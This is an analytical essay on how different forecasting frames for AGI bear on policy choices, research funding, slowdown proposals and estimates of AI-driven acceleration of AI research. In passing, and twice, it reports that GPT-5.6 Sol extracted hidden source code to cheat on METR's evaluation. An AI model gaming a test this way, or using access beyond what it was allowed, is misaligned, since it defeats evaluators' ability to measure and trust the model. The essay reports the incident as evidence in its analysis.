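In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. That November they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. None of them would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and that if developers built and deployed such systems within a decade, the results would not be normal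 at all.

They agreed just as broadly on policy. They wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and no AI control of critical systems. They also agreed that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, whether or not it led to superintelligence.

Some of this common ground has since weakened. In the statement, both camps expected partial automation to speed up AI research, "but not dramatically so". A year later, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed a threshold of dramatic acceleration. The camps had also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. At the time, the *AI 2027* team's medians ranged from 2030 to 2035. Lifland now has a median of 2027 for AI that can take over AI research. That is a different milestone, but he expects progress after it to be fast.

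Knowing someone's worldview is not enough to predict which policies they will support. A critic in *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise but thinks their policy conclusions may be right, because if AI is unlike other technologies, it is even more important not to slow down one's own defences. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, in which Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, he accepts that AI will affect jobs slowly but thinks its dangers justify restricting what companies can release.

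### When the frame changes the decision

Suppose a precaution costs 5 units and averts a loss of 100 units if AGI arrives within ten years. If the probability of AGI arriving by then is p, the precaution saves 100p units on average, so it is worth taking when p is above 5%.

A forecaster who relies on base rates might put p at 3%. She expects the precaution to save only 3 units, so she turns it down. A second extends a trend, gets 30%, and takes the precaution. These two need to settle which frame is better, or at least how far to trust each one. A third builds a causal model and gets 60%. She and the second forecaster would both take the precaution, so they don't need to settle whether trends or models are better. For a yes-or-no choice like this, the choice of frame matters only when the threshold for acting lies between the probabilities that rival frames give.

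Many policies do harm if AGI doesn't arrive, beyond what they cost. If a policy has a net gain of G when AGI comes soon and a net loss of H when it doesn't, it is worth adopting when pG is greater than (1 − p)H, which means:

p > H / (G + H)

For the original precaution, G is 95 and H is 5, which again gives 5%. The table applies the rule to other choices, using invented numbers.

| Choice | Gain if AGI comes soon | Loss if it doesn't | Threshold | Who chooses it |
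|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original precaution | 95 | 5 | 5% | Forecasters at 30% and 60% |
| Second precaution, which also costs 5 but averts only 12 more | 7 | 5 | 42% | Forecaster at 60% |
| Restricting open models, if this works well | 60 | 20 | 25% | Forecasters at 30% and 60% |
| Restricting open models, if this gains only a few months | 5 | 20 | 80% | Nobody |
| Technical expertise in government, if useful either way | Positive | None | None | Everyone |

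The second precaution shows a limit of the test. The forecasters at 30% and 60% agree about whether to prepare, but not about how much. Each further unit of spending usually achieves less than the one before, so a higher probability is needed to justify it, and eventually that threshold will fall between 30% and 60%.

The last row shows how the two camps could agree on so many policies. Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals into four groups and expect three to help however AI develops. Only the fourth, which includes open models and competition between developers, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing those policies cautiously and being ready to change course. They reject probability estimates as a basis for policy, but their advice to pursue this fourth group makes sense only if superintelligence is unlikely enough, or far enough away, for the benefits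 to outweigh the danger.

Facts about a policy can matter more than the frame. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that widely available models are only months behind the best ones, so restricting access can't gain much time. If they are right, the threshold for restricting open models in this example rises from 25% to 80%, and even the forecaster at 60% should oppose the restriction. She could learn this by studying the AI industry, without changing her forecast of when AGI will arrive.

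Even when two frames disagree, settling the dispute may not be worth much. Someone who thinks 3% and 30% are equally likely to be right has an overall probability of 16.5%, so she should take the original precaution. She should refuse it only if she is more than about 93% sure that the lower figure is right. If she takes it and the lower figure is right, she loses only 2 units on average, compared with 25 if she refuses it and the higher figure is right.

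### Long and short research bets

Research funders face a similar choice. Suppose one safety project will improve methods for current models and do 3 units of good within two years. Another, a ten-year programme of basic research, will do 10 units of good, but only if AGI hasn't arrived before it finishes. If p is the chance of AGI within those ten years, the long project is better when 10(1 − p) > 3, which means p is below 70%.

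The long project is the better choice by a wide margin under several forecasts that differ sharply about AGI and define it differently. Davidson's formula gives a chance of about 3 to 8% for the next ten years, depending on the first-year chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, in effect, gave 20% by 2039. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, so his chance for the next ten years is below 50%. Kokotajlo thinks companies will more likely than not automate AI research in 2027, so he may well put the chance above 70% and prefer the short project.

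The answer also depends on how much good the long project would do. If it would do only 4 units, the threshold falls to 25%. The expert panel would still favour the long project, but Erdil might not, so their disagreement, which did not affect the first choice, could decide this one. A funder who wants to know whether timelines matter therefore has to estimate what each project would achieve, including whether half-finished basic research would be useful and whether AI could complete it. If she can afford both projects, her timeline affects only how she divides the money.

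### The calls to slow development

A slowdown has much greater downsides than a testing team, since it delays the benefits of AI and may help competitors who don't take part. The threshold for adopting one should therefore be fairly high, and worldviews could matter most for this kind of policy. However, the 2026 calls for a slowdown were made on different grounds.

A majority of the AI researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey wanted a slowdown or a stop. They answered in December 2024, so they can't have been reacting to anything AI did in 2026. They presumably based their view mostly on what they expected more capable systems to do. Yet the survey's combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2042. This suggests many people want a slowdown without expecting AGI soon, perhaps because they think safety work will take a long time or because AI worries them for other reasons.

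Thompson's case for restricting releases is closer to present events. His examples of risks from cyberattacks and biology concern abilities that people can test now. But he also forecasts that AI will quickly become dangerous in many new areas, in ways its developers can't foresee.

Kapoor and Narayanan think this difference should affect how much justification a government needs for a restriction. They consider a restriction more extraordinary when it rests on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, when it burdens companies that didn't cause the harm, and when officials bypass the normal lawmaking process. Their example is encryption software, which the American government once restricted because criminals could use it. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

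Demonstrated harm can also persuade people who don't trust each other's forecasts. The forecaster at 3% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7 to reach the 5% threshold for the original precaution. A serious incident could easily provide that, and she could then support the precaution while still thinking AGI is probably far away. A slowdown with a 25% threshold would require a ratio of almost 11.

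But people interpret incidents through their worldviews. When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code to cheat on METR's test, someone who expects superintelligence could see a system pursuing its goal against its developers' wishes, while someone who thinks AI is a normal technology could see a badly secured test that engineers should fix. If the second person thinks such cheating is equally likely whether or not dangerous AGI is near, the likelihood ratio is 1 and her estimate should stay at 3%.

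People who share a worldview can also disagree about slowing down AI development. The critic who thinks AI is not normal wants the United States and its allies to keep control of the technology, and worries about what adversaries would do if defenders slowed down. A supporter of a slowdown could accept the same probability of dangerous AGI but expect other countries to cooperate. They disagree about how much good a slowdown would do, so a better forecast of when AGI will arrive wouldn't resolve their dispute.

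The threshold test also leaves out the effect of forecasts on events. Fisher and Severini argue that companies and states that believe AGI is inevitable will race to build it first, which makes it more likely to arrive. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Chipmakers adopted it as a schedule because none wanted to fall behind. If AI companies treat short timelines the same way, a forecast of AGI by 2028 could help bring AGI about by then. A developer that expects its rivals to build AGI by that date regardless of what it does will see little point in slowing down alone, and its rivals may be reasoning the same way.

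## Whether debate about frames displaces concrete analysis

One complaint about the debate over frames is that people argue about how to reason instead of studying chips, algorithms or AI models. Another is that talk of AGI takes attention away from the AI systems people already use. Critics often treat these as the same complaint, but someone could stop arguing about base rates and Bayes's theorem and still think only about AGI.

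### Arguing about how to reason

In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky asks when people should think they can do something unusually well. He argues against what he calls modest epistemology, roughly the habit of settling a question by deciding who is entitled to an opinion on it. One of his examples is the Bank of Japan, which he thought was harming the economy by creating too little money. A friend suggested that the bank had good reasons that outsiders couldn't see, but the friend could have said this whatever the bank was doing. Yudkowsky wants people to reason in a way that would lead them to different beliefs if the facts were different.

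He does think people should sometimes defer. If a share is too cheap, anyone who notices can make money by buying it until the price rises, so an amateur who disagrees with the market is almost certainly missing something. Nobody can make money this way from knowing better than a central bank or a hospital, so those institutions' mistakes can last. Whether to defer therefore depends on facts about the institution. By this standard, an expert panel's median date for AGI deserves much less deference than a share price, because nobody makes money by correcting the panel.

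There is still a good argument for some modesty. Suppose half the members of a group are 90% confident that AGI will arrive by 2035, and the other half are 90% confident that it won't. Whatever happens, their average Brier score will be 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 they would each have scored by saying 50%. People should usually become less confident when equally well-informed colleagues disagree with them. But this argument takes only a minute to work out, and it doesn't help determine which half is right.

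Yudkowsky advises spending most of one's time on the subject itself and less on how reliable the authorities are. He and a friend later bet on whether AI would reach a benchmark by a certain date, and the friend won hundreds of dollars. Yudkowsky thought the bet was a better use of their time than analysing each other's motives. He gave the advice in a whole book about how to think, which suggests it is hard to follow.

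People can also defer to the wrong kind of expert. In *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes*, Nanda says that audiences at his talks about what happens inside neural networks ask him whether such work will help make AGI safe, and he thinks they take his answers far too seriously. Researchers soon learn from experiments that an idea was wrong, but someone with a bad theory about how governments will respond to AGI may never find out, so a person can be excellent at research and still have poor strategic judgement. Strategy also requires knowledge of economics and politics that research doesn't test.

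Nanda thinks a good research record is only weak evidence of strategic judgement. This is a problem for surveys like AI Impacts', which selects respondents who have published at leading conferences. But he also thinks people overrate forming their own views. He recommends learning several other people's positions well enough to argue for them, then combining them. This is more deferential than Yudkowsky's approach, and probably better for a funder who can't spend years studying AI.

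Studying AI directly doesn't guarantee useful results either. Sempere complains that forecasts about AI are seldom connected to a decision. Someone considering starting a company can look up how often new companies succeed, adjust for her own record, and compare the likely income with her salary. Early questions in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress instead asked how many papers on language processing would appear by 2030, and what share of American output would come from software and information services. These questions are concrete, but it is hard to think of anyone who would act differently after learning the answers.

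Sempere suggests asking whether a particular safety research programme will succeed, or how a funder will later judge its own grants. He admits these may be worse forecasting questions, or at least less like the usual ones on Metaculus. In his experience, forecasters are often more useful when they study a topic in depth and write a report with some predictions in it. This is closer to how the field began, when forecasters tried to improve American intelligence reports that officials would use.

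### Whether AI can keep speeding up AI research

Erdil and Kokotajlo's dispute about an intelligence explosion could easily become an argument about frames, because Erdil distrusts arguments with wild conclusions and Kokotajlo doesn't. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) turn much of the dispute into arithmetic in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, where they ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding staff and computing power.

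The paper's nine authors avoid the usual term, "recursive self-improvement", and ask instead how strong the feedback is from AI to its own improvement. In a note for METR (2026), two of them point out that the term has several meanings. Some people use it for any such feedback, and others only for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, or only for full automation. Two people can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun while agreeing about everything that is happening.

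The feedback works in a loop. Better algorithms let a company train a more capable model with the same computing power. The more capable model helps with research, which leads to better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

Strength = (improvement in algorithms per 1% more research effort) × (extra research effort per 1% more capability) × (extra capability per 1% better algorithms)

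Each number is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. If the strength is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one and progress accelerates without outside help, while below 1 the improvements get smaller and the effect fades.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the first number from past growth. Algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year, and research effort had grown about threefold a year, so they set this number at 1. To measure capability, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They defined each extra point on the index as the same proportional increase in capability. On past data, the third number is then about 6.5, which means algorithms have to improve by about 15% to add one point.

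Nobody has measured the second number. If r is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra point, the loop sustains itself when:

1 × r × 6.5 > 1

This means r must be above about 0.15, so one extra point would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

To check this, Cunningham and colleagues looked at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI tools made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. The researchers think the staff probably exaggerated, so even a generous estimate is below 15% per point.

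Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself. It could still have a large effect. At 9% per point, a 15% improvement in algorithms leads to another of 9%, then one of about 5%, and so on, for a total of about two and a half times the first improvement. So METR's later finding that Anthropic's models have been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate doesn't establish that the feedback can now sustain itself.

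The conclusion is fragile, though. The table shows how the threshold changes with different estimates of how fast algorithms have improved, all of which the paper cites. (The thresholds other than 15% are new calculations.)

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Research gain needed per point | Would 9% be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% | No |
| 3-fold, as in the paper's calculation | 15% | No |
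| 3.5-fold | 13% | No |
| 10-fold | 7% | Yes |

The estimates don't all measure the same thing, since the lowest covers only the first stage of training and the highest covers the whole process. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would mean each unit of effort achieves less, which would push the threshold back up.

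Averaging over 16 points could also hide a recent change. If the first eight points did nothing for productivity and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19% per point, well above the threshold. If that gain was really only twofold, the recent figure would be 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing. In their note for METR, they call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

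People who use different frames can use this model. Someone who extends trends can recalculate the strength of the loop each year and estimate when it will reach 1. Someone who prefers base rates can start from industries such as farming and semiconductors, where steady progress has needed more and more research. Even a follower of Popper can accept the result as a conditional prediction, since it describes what follows if the three numbers have certain values.

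The model also gives opponents something specific to disagree about. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding more compute and more AI agents will bring more waste and repetition, so progress will look more linear than exponential. In the model, each extra point would then add less to research as AI models improve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI able to design its own successor could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Repeating the same measurements on the next few AI models would provide evidence for one view or the other.

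Narayanan and Kapoor could accept a strength above 1 and still expect AI to transform the economy slowly. The paper separates the abilities that improve algorithms from those that matter for other work, and allows that only the first group might accelerate. This could happen because a computer can quickly check whether a new algorithm runs faster, while much other work is harder to check. In the model, machines can design better machines without setting off the intelligence explosion that the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 would certainly follow. This happens if the difficulty of finding improvements rises fast enough, or if research runs short of computing power or data.

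The calculation does depend on a frame in one respect, because it treats capability as a single score. Pluralists about intelligence will object, but they can now make their objection precise by naming an ability that AI research needs and the index doesn't measure.

Cunningham and colleagues also want AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models. They suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the computing power. A government could ask for these figures now, which makes the paper more useful for decisions than most of the forecasts Sempere criticises.

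### AGI and the systems people already use

The AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Its main example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who played down AI's harm to the climate by arguing that people won't coordinate well enough to solve climate change, but AGI might solve it. This reasoning would justify any present harm. The institute adds that if AGI seems inevitable, governments have an excuse not to deal with the effects AI is already having.

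Müller and Spielkamp of the German organisation AlgorithmWatch make a related case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They say they take long-term risks seriously but object to how some people calculate them. If a funder counts everyone who might ever live, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people alive today. Rights and dignity lose out because nobody can multiply them in the same way. This is a strong objection to letting one enormous number decide everything, but a much weaker one to forecasting AGI. A government that gives no thought to the distant future may still want to know when AI could replace most office workers.

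Müller and Spielkamp also give examples of money and influence. Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research. In 2022, one of its technology policy fellows joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. These examples show that people worried about AGI had resources and access. To establish displacement, Müller and Spielkamp would also need to show that the money or the senators' time would otherwise have gone to addressing present harms.

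Some AI researchers think the goal of AGI harms their field. More than a dozen of them wrote a 2025 paper against treating AGI as the "north-star goal" of AI research, and Hendrix (2025) interviewed three of them in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said the word creates an illusion of consensus. People assume everyone knows what AGI means and wants it, so they don't discuss what else AI could be for. She had worked on technology that helps people do particular things, which doesn't require general intelligence.

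The paper also argues that pursuing AGI leads to bad science. Eryk Salvaggio said that when a new model does something impressive, people take it as confirmation of whatever theory they already had about how it works, when scientists should ask whether it works for the reason they predicted. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, the paper's lead author, accepted that all these problems exist elsewhere in AI research but thought the vagueness of "AGI" made them worse. He was also surprised by how thoughtful many accounts of AGI were.

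Blili-Hamelin wants people to talk more about their underlying disagreements, especially about what is worth building, which is the opposite of what someone tired of arguments about frames wants. AI Now can't avoid the subject either, because when someone uses the promise of AGI to excuse a harm today, critics have to ask how likely AGI is and how soon it would help. The institute cites a survey from early 2025 in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That evidence is old, but it is the right kind of reply to Schmidt.

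The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the displacement claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments, 10,800 people in total from the United States and Britain read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms, such as bias, or its benefits. They then said how worried they were about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Every group was more concerned about present harms than about extinction.

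This is good evidence against the idea that frightening stories about the future make the public forget about the present, but it doesn't test the claims about money and politics. A person can worry about two things at once, but a funder can't spend the same dollar twice, and a senator has limited time for hearings. Reading a few headlines is also a much weaker influence than years of lobbying or a career spent among people who all expect AGI soon.

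Researchers could test these claims by checking whether funders cut grants for work on present harms as they spent more on AGI, and whether legislators held fewer hearings on bias or privacy. The answer isn't obvious, because fear of AGI can also bring in money that would not otherwise have gone to AI policy, and some of that money pays for work that helps with present systems. METR tests models because it worries about what later ones could do, but it also caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, which any company that uses a model to write software would want to know.

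### When the facts don't settle it

Concrete analysis can't resolve every dispute. After the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the two sides still disagreed widely, partly because they made different assumptions about how fast the world usually changes and how much to trust a long argument. They could examine those assumptions only by discussing how to reason.

Such discussions can improve later work on AI itself. Kokotajlo's complaint about the phrase "outside view" encourages forecasters to say which method they mean, so that others can check it. But finding a flaw in one frame is not enough reason to switch to another. Sempere suspects that forecasters' lists of hypotheses often omit the correct account of AI's future, and he points out that Yudkowsky's institute failed to foresee the rise of language models. Yet he thinks replacing probabilities with scenario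 planning could be worse, because planners may assume even more about what is coming and have no way of noticing that all their scenarios are wrong.

A debate about frames is worth having when people have compared their evidence, still disagree, and would act differently depending on who is right. Suppose one official thinks the strength of the loop in AI research is 0.6 and another thinks it is 1.2. They should first find out which of the three numbers they disagree about. If one believes Anthropic's staff and the other doesn't, they need an experiment. A company could give a newer model to some research teams and an older one to others, and measure how much each team achieves.

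If they disagree about whether benchmark scores reflect research ability, that experiment won't settle the matter, and they have to discuss what would count as evidence. Under the threshold test, they can still postpone that discussion if both would require the same reports from AI companies this year. They need to have it before writing a law that restricts any model above a certain score, because the law would depend on whether the score measures what they think it does.
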